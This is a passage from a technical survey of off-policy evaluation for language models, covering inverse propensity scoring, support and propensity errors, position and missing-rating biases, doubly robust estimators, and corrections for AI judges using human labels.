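More recent evidence also suggests that length can create the appearance of agreement. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) scored text by the ratio between the probabilities it gets from a standard assistant and from the same assistant after further training on answers written by people. They made three such scores, using different collections of human answers. All three detected human writing, almost always ranking a human answer above the assistant's, but they agreed only weakly with people's preferences in three datasets. When Yuan and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, the agreement fell to chance or reversed. This doesn't directly test U(π), because a ratio of two models' probabilities is a different measure from one model's probability. It does suggest that studies relating a model's probabilities to human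 preferences should compare responses of similar length.

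## What must hold for the estimate to be unbiased

A reweighted log gives an unbiased estimate of V(π) only if several conditions hold. The old model must have been able to produce everything the new one can, and the developer must know both models' propensities. People must judge a list the same way whichever model produced it. The raters, the period and the queries in the log must match those the developer cares about. Judgements must not be missing for reasons related to quality, and the developer must not have used the same judgements to choose the policy. Counting matches on the new model's own lists removes the conditions that concern the old model, but the others still apply.

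### Support

Suppose the log can never contain the list ab. If the evaluated policy π produces ab 30% of the time, and a person always prefers the first response in ab, IPS misses that contribution of 0.3. It averages 0.286 when the true value is 0.586. A longer log would reduce the variance of the estimate but not this bias.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the bias of IPS is minus the reward the new policy would have earned where the old one had zero probability. For lists and a single query,

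$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi)] - V(\pi) = -\sum_{A:\ \pi_0(A) = 0} \pi(A)\, r(A).$$

Since r is never negative, missing lists can only lower the estimate. Missing a list that people always disagree with does not bias the estimate. For example, if the log lacked cb instead of ab, IPS would still average 0.586.

The direction of the bias depends on how the developer scores a judgement. With a baseline β, the estimator in the example averages 0.286 + 0.3β, as if people agreed with the missing lists a fraction β of the time. Plain IPS sets β to 0, which is equivalent to assuming they never agree. Computing the estimate once with β = 0 and once with β = 1 gives the lowest and highest values compatible with the log, here 0.286 and 0.586. Sachdeva and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained policies with IPS. Shifting all rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 made the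 policies much worse, although the shift does not change which policy is best.

Common ways of generating text cause support failures. Top-p truncation keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, up to a total probability of p. If we treat the three responses in the example as single tokens and set p to 0.8, the logging policy keeps c and b and never produces a. IPS then averages 0.086. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Likewise, a system that always listed its two most likely responses in order would log only cb, and IPS would average zero.

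Truncation matters more for long answers, because one excluded token is enough to exclude the whole answer. If each token the new model writes has a 0.1% chance of being one the old model had cut off, about 39% of its 500-token answers contain at least one such token.

The weights can be used to test for full support, because they average 1 when it holds. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that otherwise they average 1 minus the probability that the new policy gives to responses the log cannot contain. The average is 0.7 when ab is missing and 0.16 under the truncation above. With ab missing, 100 records would estimate the average with a standard error of about 0.07, which is small enough to detect that it is below 1.

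The test cannot distinguish an impossible list from a very rare one. Suppose π₀ produces ab once in 10,000 lists. Support then holds and IPS is unbiased, but a log of 5,000 records has a 61% chance of containing no ab, and the estimate is then close to 0.286. Each ab record that does appear has a weight of 3,000 and raises the estimate by 0.6. The estimates average to the correct value over many logs, but almost every one is far off. Sachdeva and colleagues' guarantee for their test also weakens as the logging policy's smallest nonzero probability falls, and for long text that probability is so small that the guarantee is useless. Language models that sample without truncation usually have support only in the formal sense that no response has zero probability.

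There are several remedies:

- The developer can evaluate a restricted policy that discards whatever the log cannot contain and draws again. In large logs the self-normalised estimator does this automatically. In the example it gives 0.286/0.7, or 0.408, which is the correct value of a policy that behaves like π but never lists ab.
- A fitted model of the human can fill the gap with predictions. Doubly robust estimators do this too, so where support is missing they depend entirely on the fitted model. When Sachdeva and colleagues gave the fitted model fewer features to work with, the policies they trained with a doubly robust estimator became substantially less accurate.
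- The developer can consider only policies that give little probability to the missing responses. Sachdeva and colleagues recommend this for training, since it needs no fitted model and limits the possible bias directly.
- People can judge the missing part. The developer samples lists from the new model, keeps those that the log could not have contained, and collects judgements on those alone. If they make up 30% of the new model's lists, 100 judgements determine their contribution to within a standard error of 1.5 points.

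SetIPS needs support only for sets. If the log contains ba but never ab, people have chosen between a and b, so the corrected SetIPS still averages 0.586 as long as they ignore the order.

### Correct propensities

If the developer divides by an incorrect propensity π̂₀(A), the contribution of each list is wrong by the ratio π₀(A)/π̂₀(A):

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi)] = \sum_A \pi(A)\, r(A)\, \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\hat\pi_0(A)}.$$

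The bias can be upward or downward, as happens with sampling temperature, a setting that is easy to get wrong. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so low temperatures favour the most likely tokens. Suppose the developer computes π₀'s propensities at temperature 1, and again treat the three responses as single tokens. The true value is 0.586, but IPS averages 0.317 if the old system actually ran at temperature 0.5, and 0.775 if it ran at temperature 2.

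Small errors in token probabilities compound over a long text, because the text's probability is the product of them. If the developer's probability for each token under the logging policy is 1% too low, the weight of a 500-token answer is about 152 times too large. Forgetting the system prompt can cause an even larger error, since it changes the probability of nearly every token. The log should therefore record the exact model version, system prompt, temperature and truncation settings.

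Landesberg and Narayan checked their weights by generating responses with the same model and prompt as the logging policy, changing only the random seed, and calculating weights as if this "clone" were a new policy. Every weight should have been exactly 1, for an effective sample size of 100%, but they got 26%. They attribute the shortfall to nondeterminism in the hosting service and to rounding differences that add up over the tokens. Any developer can repeat this check without human judgements before trusting a weight.

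Some propensities are unavailable. To calculate a weight, the developer has to feed the old model's text to the new model and read off the probability of each token, a procedure called teacher forcing. Landesberg and Narayan reported in January 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not support this for their chat models, and they found only one company hosting open models that supported it reliably. Recording the old model's probabilities as it writes each answer supplies the denominator of the weight, but the numerator still requires the new model's probability for text it did not write. For a closed model, the remaining model-free option is to count matches on its own lists.

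#### Rescaling over the most frequent responses

The rescaling that Bhargava and colleagues suggest changes the policy under evaluation. If the new model gives the retained responses a total probability of 1%, the estimate describes how the model would choose among responses that together make up 1% of its output.

Rescaling also prevents the test above from detecting the problem. Once both policies' probabilities sum to one over the same pool, the weights average 1 whether the pool covers nearly all of the new model's output or almost none. The developer should report the new model's total probability for the pool before rescaling.

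The rescaled propensities must also describe how the old system produced its lists. Suppose a, b and c are long texts, with probabilities of 2, 3 and 5 in a billion under the old model and 5, 3 and 2 in a billion under the new one. Rescaling gives the two policies of the running example. But the old model drew from its full range of texts, so it listed each pair almost equally often in either order, while the rescaled formula implies that the more probable text comes first more often. If the developer keeps only the records in which both responses belong to the pool, IPS averages 0.742, whereas the true value is 0.586 for the rescaled new policy and about 0.5 for the new model writing freely. To avoid this mismatch, the old system would have to draw its lists from the pool using the rescaled probabilities.

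### Judgements that do not depend on the policy

IPS reuses people's judgements of the old model's lists and assumes they would have judged the same lists the same way if the new model had produced them. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found a situation where this assumption is false.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the worker moved a slider between punishment (−50) and reward (50). The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. For two rounds it walked straight through the green squares, took a safe but roundabout route, or took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route. On average, workers rewarded the first step of that round only when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour. Their average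 response was +9.8 if the dog had been walking through the green squares, −18.3 if it had been taking the roundabout route, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best route.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour. This would be a problem for evaluation. In the earlier example with star ratings, π averages 3.6 and π₀ averages 2.4. If people reported only the difference from the policy's usual standard, the average rating of a policy's own responses would be zero for every policy. Reweighted ratings from π₀'s log would average 1.2, which is π's improvement over π₀, not the average star rating of either.

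Comparisons are probably less vulnerable than ratings. If twenty careless answers in a row lower someone's standards, the lower standards apply to both answers in the next pair, so the person may still prefer the same one. The workers in the experiment also knew they were training a single learner, whereas a person who compares two unlabelled answers often doesn't know which model wrote them. The risk is greater when one person judges a long run of answers from one model, or talks to it for an hour and then rates it. The developer can reduce this risk by hiding the models' identities and mixing several models' responses in each session.

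Judgements also change with time. An answer that correctly named a head of government two years ago may be wrong today, and people's expectations of chatbots have risen. Estimates from an old log will tend to be too high for a new model that repeats the old model's outdated answers. Landesberg and Narayan suggest using shorter periods of logged data when products or safety rules change. The developer can also test for a shift directly by having people judge some of the old lists again. With 400 lists, the developer could reliably detect a shift of about 10 points in the share of matches, or a smaller one if most people give the same answer both times.

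The choice of raters matters for the same reason. In the earlier example, where 60% of people rank the responses a, b, c and 40% rank them c, b, a, the new policy's value is 0.517. If the log came from that group but the split is reversed among the product's users, the value for those users is 0.483, so the policy agrees with them slightly less than half the time rather than slightly more. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) surveyed 1,500 participants on their backgrounds and stated preferences, alongside collecting their feedback, and focused on value-laden and culturally controversial topics, where people often disagree. With records like these, a developer can weight raters to match the intended users, provided the log includes some raters from every relevant group. This condition applies to on-policy judgements too.

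### Position bias

If a person always picks the response shown first, and the screen shows the responses in the policy's own order, every policy has a value of 1. Both the on-policy count and IPS are unbiased for this value, since it is the correct probability that the person picks the policy's first response. But the value has nothing to do with preference, because the person chooses only by position.

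The estimators that ignore order fail differently. The corrected SetIPS assumes that someone who picked a from the list ab would also have picked it from ba, so for the same person it averages 0.488 in the running example. That average is neither an estimate of V(π) = 1 nor a measure of preference.

Measured effects in people are much milder. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of comparisons, favoured the second response by 5.1%. The paper suggests that position may have influenced them, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which used data with randomised positions, people chose the second response almost exactly half the time. This rules out a large average bias in that data, though opposite biases in different people could still cancel out.

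If the whole 5.1% came from annotators choosing the second response regardless of content, and the screen showed the responses in the policy's order, a true value of 0.586 would become 0.556. This bias matters more for long text, where V(π) for pairs usually lies within a quarter of a percentage point of 50%. The same habit would move every policy's value there by about 2.5 points, ten times the largest difference from 50% that preferences could produce.

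The order of the responses often affects AI judges more than it affects people. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, the judges chose whichever response came first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports 27 runs in which language models chose between texts, and the order decided the choice on a median of 40% of the items. A developer who replaces people with an AI judge can't assume that the effect of order will be as small as it is for people.

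The standard remedy is to shuffle the responses on the screen. Someone who always picks the first position then agrees with every policy on half of all pairs, so their choices are uninformative but don't make any policy look good. Shuffling also satisfies the assumption behind SetIPS, because what people see no longer depends on the policy's order. Choices made by position still dilute real preferences. If people choose by position 5% of the time, a value of 0.586 falls to 0.582.

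To measure position bias, researchers show the same pair in both orders. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), human raters saw 15 pairs of responses to each instruction and the same 15 pairs reversed. The evidence of bias is a difference between how often raters pick the first position both times and how often they pick the second both times, as in the 15.0% and 4.2% for AI judges. The total isn't enough, because someone with no position bias who picks the worse response 20% of the time will still pick the same position twice in 32% of pairs, equally often the first and the second.

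### Matching queries and missing ratings

The estimate applies to the mix of queries in the log. Suppose a new model's first response is the favourite on 55% of factual questions and 70% of writing requests. A log with four factual questions for every writing request gives a value of 0.58. If the product's users send equal numbers of each, the value for them is 0.625. The developer can correct for this difference by weighting the logged queries to match the users' mix, as long as the log contains every kind of query they send.

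Cleaning the data can unintentionally change the mix of conversations. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* removed repeated prompts, conversations in languages other than English, and everything after the first exchange. These steps are reasonable for studying AI judges, but an evaluation that used them would cover only the first exchange of English conversations and would give common and rare prompts equal weight.

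Missing ratings are harder to correct, because people may rate the answers they like and ignore the rest. Suppose people give answers a, b and c five, three and one stars, but rate only 90% of a's appearances, 60% of b's and 30% of c's. The new policy's true average is 3.6 stars, but the ratings it receives average 4.1, even when they are collected on its own answers.

The correction is to divide by the probability of a rating, as survey statisticians do for people who don't reply. If oₜ is 1 when record t has a judgement and 0 when it doesn't, and pₜ is the probability that it has one, the IPS estimator becomes

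$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_t \frac{o_t}{p_t}\, w_t\, m_t.$$

The estimate is unbiased if pₜ is correct and never zero, and if, given what the developer recorded, whether someone left a judgement is unrelated to what that judgement would have been. The developer can't verify the last condition from the log, because it doesn't contain the missing judgements. The best check is to ask a random sample of the people who left no rating. Otherwise, the developer can calculate limits on the average rating. For example, if people rated 80% of answers, at an average of 4.2 on a scale of 1 to 5 stars, the average over all answers could be from 3.6 to 4.4.

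#### A health-coaching pilot

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, faced most of these problems at once. Seven students used a language-model health coach and could rate each reply from one to five stars; they rated 280 of 350. The researchers wanted to know what would have happened if the coach had made different choices about whether to use a tool, such as a web search, and whether to answer concisely or in detail.

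Reweighting these choices is much easier than reweighting whole texts. There were four options for tools and two for style, so the weights stayed moderate. The researchers clipped weights at 50, and at most 0.29% of them reached that limit.

The coach had not recorded its propensities, so Ozolcer and Bae estimated them with classifiers. The predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 5 percentage points for style and about 16 points for tools. An error of 16 points can turn a propensity of 0.30 into 0.14, which more than doubles the weight. Ozolcer and Bae acknowledge that this can bias the reweighted estimates.

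They also fitted a model to predict which replies received ratings. Given one rated and one unrated reply, the model assigned the rated one the higher probability 71% of the time, so ratings were not missing purely by chance. Their estimator for satisfaction divides by this fitted probability, as in the formula above, and adds predictions of the ratings themselves.

Always using a tool had the highest estimated total value, 0.304 (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.524), while never using one scored 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198). The total depends on how the researchers weighted its components. Never using a tool scored higher on both of the components they also reported separately (tool outcomes with engagement, and user satisfaction). They found that always using tools seemed to harm users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. But the seven users were divided among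 four groups, so this result may reflect only one or two people.

Ozolcer and Bae take each logged conversation up to a given point and estimate what a different next reply would have earned. They explicitly do not claim an unbiased estimate of a policy's value over a whole conversation. A coach that had used more tools from the start would have had different conversations, with different questions from the users. Average ratings fell from 4.36 in the first five turns to 4.12 after the fifteenth, so the history probably matters. Removing this bias would require weights for the entire conversation, which multiply over turns and soon become extreme.

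### Choosing the policy with the highest estimate

An estimator can be unbiased for every policy on a list and still overstate the value of the policy that scores highest, because a policy is more likely to score highest when its estimate is too high by chance. Suppose ten new models all have a true value of 0.586, and the developer evaluates each on a separate log of 5,000 records like those in the running example. Each IPS estimate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The highest of the ten estimates will be 2.4 points too high on average, and with 50 models the highest will be 3.5 points too high.

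Using one log for all the models reduces this effect when the models are similar, because the errors in their estimates are then highly correlated. With a correlation of 0.97, the figure given earlier for two neighbouring policies, the excess for ten models falls to about 0.4 points. Models that differ widely have less correlated errors and tend to have larger weights, so the developer should expect more exaggeration when searching through a varied group.

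More data shrinks this bias, unless support is missing. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards between −1 and 0, where a good policy averages −0.1 and a bad one averages −0.7. If the bad policy gives at least 60% of its probability to actions that the log cannot contain, IPS may select it even with unlimited data, because each missing action counts as 0, the best possible reward. When outcomes are 0 or 1, missing actions count as failures, so the search favours policies that resemble the old one.

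Landesberg and Narayan recommend deciding in advance which comparisons matter and correcting statistically for the number of policies examined. An unbiased estimate of the winning policy's value, as with a policy trained on the log, requires judgements set aside beforehand or new judgements of its own responses.

### Conditions by estimator

The table covers the model-free estimators of V(π), with the corrected probability q in the two that use sets.

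| Condition | On-policy count | On-policy set estimator | IPS | SetIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The logging policy can produce whatever the evaluated policy can | Not needed | Not needed | Needed for every list that people might agree with | Needed for every set |
| Correct probabilities for the logging policy | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Correct probabilities for the evaluated policy | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
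| People judge a list the same way whichever policy wrote it | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| People ignore the policy's order, or the screen shuffles it | Needed only for V(π) to measure preference | Needed | Needed only for V(π) to measure preference | Needed |
| Raters, period and queries match the intended use | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Missing judgements are unrelated to the verdict, or the developer corrects for them | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
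| The same judgements played no part in choosing the policy | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |

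## Adding a fitted model of the human

The estimators described so far use each judgement only for the responses that the person saw. A model of the human, fitted to those judgements, can predict how people would judge other responses. If people have preferred answers with a worked example in 400 old comparisons, the model can predict that they will prefer such answers from the new policy, although nobody has judged those. These predictions can fill gaps in support, reduce variance and, in some cases, remove the need for propensities. If they are wrong, they bias some estimators, however long the log is.

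### The direct method

Bhargava and colleagues describe each query and response with a list of numbers, φ(x, a), and fit a Plackett-Luce model in which the response's score is exp(φ(x, a)ᵀθ). In their test on real text, φ consists of 768 numbers that another language model computes from the prompt and response. The fitted parameters θ̂ are those that make the recorded rankings most probable:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_t \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \frac{\exp[\phi(x_t, a^{*}_{t,i})^\top \theta]}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} \exp[\phi(x_t, a^{*}_{t,j})^\top \theta]},$$

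where a\*ₜ,ᵢ is the response that the person ranked i-th. The predicted probability that the first response on a list is the favourite is then

$$\hat r(x, A) = \frac{\exp[\phi(x, a_1)^\top \hat\theta]}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp[\phi(x, a_i)^\top \hat\theta]}.$$

The direct method averages this prediction over the lists that the evaluated policy produces:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_t)}\left[\hat r(x_t, A)\right].$$

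The developer has the new model write many lists, applies the fitted function to each and averages the results. The developer doesn't need to know how likely the model was to write each list, so the method also works for a closed model that returns only text.

No finite scores can represent the perfectly consistent preferences in the running example, so developers would usually penalise extreme scores. Suppose the penalised fit assigns scores of 9, 3 and 1 to a, b and c. The model predicts that the person prefers a to b with probability 0.75, b to c with probability 0.75 and a to c with probability 0.9. Averaging these predictions over π's lists gives 0.554, about 0.03 below the true value of 0.586.

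A model of the wrong form can do much worse. Suppose the old answers were 50 to 200 words long, people preferred longer ones, and length is the model's only feature. The new policy's answers are 400 to 600 words long, and at that length people prefer shorter ones. The fitted model will then predict the wrong preference for most of the new lists. Fitting it to more judgements of the old answers would not correct these predictions and would make them more confident.

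### The doubly robust estimator

The log contains evidence of how wrong the model is, because each record shows both what the model predicted and what the person chose. The doubly robust estimator adds the average error to the direct method's estimate, using the same weights as IPS:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \hat V_{\text{DM}}(\pi) + \frac{1}{n} \sum_t w_t \left[m_t - \hat r(x_t, A_t)\right].$$

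It is unbiased if either the propensities or the model is correct. Both proofs are short. For a single query, leaving out x, suppose first that the propensities are correct and that r̂ is any function the developer chose before seeing the log:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi)] &= \sum_A \pi(A)\, \hat r(A) + \sum_A \pi_0(A)\, \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} \left[r(A) - \hat r(A)\right] \\
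&= \sum_A \pi(A)\, \hat r(A) + \sum_A \pi(A)\, r(A) - \sum_A \pi(A)\, \hat r(A) = V(\pi).
\end{aligned}
$$

The model's predictions cancel, so it doesn't matter how bad they are. Now suppose that the model is correct, so r̂ = r, but the weights ŵ are wrong:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi)] = \sum_A \pi(A)\, r(A) + \sum_A \pi_0(A)\, \hat w(A) \left[r(A) - r(A)\right] = V(\pi).$$

The correction averages zero whatever the weights are, and the direct method is already right.

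With correct propensities, the quality of the model affects only the variance:

| Model, in the running example | Direct method | Doubly robust, average | Doubly robust, variance per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 0 (plain IPS) | 0 | 0.586 | 1.211 |
| Always predicts 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.586 | 0.539 |
| Scores of 9, 3 and 1 | 0.554 | 0.586 | 0.115 |
| Scores of 1, 3 and 9 (preferences reversed) | 0.446 | 0.586 | 1.309 |
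| Exactly correct | 0.586 | 0.586 | 0 |

A model that always predicts 0.5 contains no information about people and gives the same estimator as IPS with a baseline of 0.5. A model that is confidently wrong makes the estimate noisier than it would be with no model.

The zero in the last row depends on the person being perfectly consistent. If the person picked the less preferred response 20% of the time, the variance would be 1.066 for plain IPS and 0.350 for the doubly robust estimator with a correct model. No model can predict which choices will be careless, and the weights magnify that noise. A fresh judgement that the developer counts without weighting has a variance of 0.247.

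When both parts are wrong, the bias for a single query is

$$\sum_A \pi(A) \left[\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\hat\pi_0(A)} - 1\right] \left[r(A) - \hat r(A)\right],$$

which is small if, for each list, at least one of the two errors is small. In the earlier examples of a wrong sampling temperature, where IPS averages 0.317 and 0.775, the doubly robust estimator with the scores of 9, 3 and 1 averages 0.553 and 0.608. This is far better than IPS, but the direct method's 0.554 is about as good, because corrections with bad weights do not reliably improve on the model.

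Bhargava and colleagues state that the guarantee holds when the direct method is unbiased, but their proof assumes the stronger condition that the model is right for every list. A model that predicts 0.586 for every list gives the correct value by the direct method because its errors cancel. But if the old system ran at temperature 0.5 and the developer assumed 1, the doubly robust estimator with this model would average only 0.528. A model fitted to a finite log is never exactly right for every list, so this half of the guarantee is a large-sample result.

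### Fitting the model on separate judgements

The first proof assumes that r̂ is fixed before anyone collects the log. If the developer fits the model to the same records, its errors on them will be smaller than its errors on new lists, and the correction will be too small. In the extreme case, the model memorises every logged choice, so its errors on the log are all zero and the doubly robust estimate equals the direct method's estimate, however poor the model's predictions are for the new policy's lists.

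This matters more when the model is more flexible. Suppose the developer fits only one parameter, the share of matches in the log, and uses it as a constant prediction. In the running example, the bias is then −0.17/n for n judgements, which is less than 0.2 percentage points with 100 judgements. A reward model with billions of parameters can come much closer to memorising its data.

The usual solution is cross-fitting. The developer divides the log into, say, five parts, fits the model on four of them and computes the correction on the fifth. The developer repeats this until each part has been held out once, then averages the five estimates. Every judgement is then used in a correction, but only for a model that was not fitted on it. Xu and colleagues recommend cross-fitting when no independently trained model is available. A downloaded reward model is not necessarily independent, because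 its training data may have included the log if it is public.

### AI judges with a few human labels

The developer can use an AI judge as the model of the human, instead of a model fitted to its own log. The judge can be a language model prompted to pick the better response, or a public reward model. Such judges are cheap enough to score every response, but their errors are systematic. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for these errors with a smaller set of human-labelled responses.

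Suppose the AI judge scores N lists from the evaluated policy, and people judge n of them that the developer picks at random. If f is the judge's score for a list, between 0 and 1, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{PPI}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i - f_i).$$

For example, the judge might agree with the policy's first response on 71% of 20,000 lists. On the 500 lists that people also judged, the judge agrees with it on 70% and people agree with it on 60%. The judge therefore overestimates agreement by about 10 points, and the corrected estimate is 61%.

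This is the doubly robust estimator with every weight equal to 1, because the lists come from the evaluated policy. The average of f cancels, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is. The estimator needs no propensities, but the lists that people label must be a random sample of the scored lists. If the developer sends people only the lists that were difficult for the judge, the correction will measure only the judge's errors on those lists.

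The same version of the judge must also score both sets of lists. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that scores for the same responses can change when the evaluator changes. They compared judges of different sizes and successive releases on four datasets. Stronger judges had less position and length bias but still had some. Among neighbouring versions, only the step from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters gave a robust improvement. Asking one judge repeatedly and pooling its answers helped little when its errors were correlated.

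Correcting a judge for a known bias without using human labels can make it agree less with people. A judge's preference for long answers, for example, is an error only to the extent that people don't share it, and measuring that takes human labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for length bias on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores. The human scores rose with length (correlation 0.79), and the correction reduced the share of the best summaries the judge recovered from 0.52 to 0.43, over 20 articles.

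### How many labels an AI judge saves

Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, applied the idea to win rates. They multiply the judge's contribution by a coefficient α. If z is the human's verdict (1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie) and ẑ is the judge's, the contribution of each human-labelled comparison is

$$z - \alpha(\hat z - \mu),$$

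where μ is the judge's average verdict over all the comparisons. This is unbiased for any fixed α. The best choice is α = Cov(z, ẑ)/Var(ẑ), which reduces the variance to (1 − ρ²)Var(z), where ρ is the correlation between the judge and the human. The judge can therefore replace at most a share ρ² of the human labels. A judge that contradicted people every time would save as many labels as a perfect one, with α = −1. A judge whose verdicts had no correlation with people's would save none.

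Zhou and colleagues report modest savings in human labels, up to 12.2% with a ready-made judge and up to 24.8% after training the judge on human comparisons of other models. These savings imply correlations of about 0.35 and 0.50 between the judge's verdicts and people's. Halving the number of human labels would require a correlation of 0.71, which means the judge would agree with people about 85% of the time if wins and losses are equally common. In the earlier comparison that took 8,200 judgements, a 24.8% saving is about 2,000 judgements, worth roughly $3,000 at crowdworker prices and $8,000 to $65,000 at the lawyers' rates.

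Two limits apply to these savings:

- **The pool must be large.** The formula treats μ as known, but the developer has to estimate it from the scored comparisons. With k human labels among n scored comparisons, the variance is Var(z)[(1 − ρ²)/k + ρ²/n]. If ρ² is 0.25, matching the precision of 1,000 human labels takes 769 labels with a pool of 10,000 comparisons and 857 with a pool of 2,000. With a pool of 1,000, it takes all 1,000.
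- **People are inconsistent.** If people pick their settled favourite only 80% of the time, as the repeated comparisons described earlier roughly suggest, even a judge that knew every favourite would have a correlation of only 0.6 with their choices, assuming wins and losses are equally common. It could save at most 36% of the labels.

The developer can estimate ρ² from a small batch of human labels before deciding whether to use a judge. Estimating α and the win rate from the same labels introduces a small bias, which Zhou and colleagues found negligible in their experiments.

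### When the human labels come from another policy

It would be cheaper still to have the judge score the new policy's lists and take the correction from an old log. The average estimate is then

$$V(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi}[f(A) - r(A)] - \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi_0}[f(A) - r(A)].$$

The last two terms are the judge's average errors on the new and old policies, and the estimate is unbiased only if they are equal. In the running example, a judge that always outputs 0.5 has an average of 0.5, and the correction from the old log is 0.414 − 0.5. The corrected estimate is therefore 0.414, the old policy's value, which is further from the true value of 0.586 than the uncorrected 0.5. The correction also worsens the estimate from the judge with scores of 9, 3 and 1, moving it from 0.554 to 0.523.

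The two errors will probably differ in practice. A judge that overrates long answers will overrate a policy more if it writes longer ones, and developers often train the new policy against a similar judge.

Another correction uses the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes them in the estimate and allows them to vary between groups of responses, because uneven judge performance can make an evaluation biased or unstable. In the simplest version, the judge reports a match on a share t of the lists where people would find one and on a share u of the others. It then reports matches on a share s = tV + u(1 − V) of all lists, so V = (s − u)/(t − u). Suppose t is 0.8 and u is 0.3 for both policies, and the true values of V are 0.4 for the old policy and 0.6 for the new one. The judge reports 0.5 and 0.6. Its average error on the old policy is 0.1,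 and subtracting that from its result for the new policy gives 0.5, whereas the formula gives the correct 0.6. But the formula needs t and u to be the same for both policies, and that can also easily fail if the judge favours one policy's style.

Weighting the correction by the ratio of propensities avoids both assumptions. This gives the doubly robust estimator again, with an AI judge as the model and the same requirements for support and correct propensities.

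### Doubly robust estimates of the win rate

Xu and colleagues also add a fitted model to their reweighted estimate of the win rate. Let g(y, y′) be the model's probability that a person prefers y to y′, and let Z be 1 if the person preferred the first response in a record, Y₁, to the second, Y₂, and 0 otherwise. The record then contributes

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_{a=1}^{2} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[g(y, Y_a)\right] + \frac{1}{2} \left[w(Y_1) - w(Y_2)\right] \left[Z - g(Y_1, Y_2)\right],$$

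where w(y) is π's probability of y divided by the reference policy's. The first term is the direct method. The second uses each comparison twice, once from each response's point of view, and this reduces the variance.

Even an uninformative model can greatly reduce the variance. In the running example, where the win rate is 0.695, reweighting alone gives a variance of 0.187 per record. Setting g to 0.5 for every pair lowers it to 0.041. A fresh comparison between the two policies has a variance of 0.140, so with the example's mild weights, one logged record is worth more than three fresh comparisons.

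Xu and colleagues assume that these ratios have an upper bound, and that the preference model and any estimate of the reference policy are fitted on data outside the log or by cross-fitting. They prove that the estimator's bias depends on the product of the two models' errors. If both errors shrink quickly enough as data accumulate, the estimator's error approaches the lowest that any regular estimator can achieve in large samples.

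They tested this on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of human judges so that they could calculate the true win rate, 0.681. They used random numbers between 0 and 1 as the wrong preference model, and the language model before its fine-tuning as the wrong reference policy. Over 500 simulations, the error was small when either component was correct and the sample was moderately large. When both were wrong, the error was much larger and hardly fell beyond 800 records. This agrees with the theory, although a sentiment classifier is far more consistent than people are.

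Xu and colleagues mainly aim to train policies by maximising this estimate. They clip the ratios during training, so the quantity they maximise no longer has the exact guarantee. GPT-4o preferred summaries from the trained policies to those from seven variants of DPO in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, start from prediction-powered inference, which they describe as designed mainly for labelled and unlabelled data from the same distribution. Their method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), has an AI judge compare the new policy's responses with the reference policy's, then subtracts an estimate of the judge's bias. The estimate comes from n human comparisons of responses that a third policy, h, may have written:

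$$\frac{1}{2n} \sum_i (\hat Z_i - Z_i)\, \frac{\pi(Y_{i1})\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y_{i2}) - \pi(Y_{i2})\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y_{i1})}{h(Y_{i1})\,h(Y_{i2})}.$$

Here Ẑ is the judge's verdict and Z is the human's. If the reference policy wrote the human-labelled responses, one ratio in each product is 1 and the correction is the same as Xu and colleagues'. Otherwise the weight is the product of two ratios, so if each ratio is 20, the weight is 400.

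Xia and colleagues assume that the ratios stay between fixed limits and that the judge seldom disagrees with people. They prove that DIPO also reaches the lowest possible error in large samples when AI labels far outnumber human labels. That result requires the judge's probabilities to approach the human ones. If the propensities are known, a persistently biased judge would make the estimate noisier but not biased.

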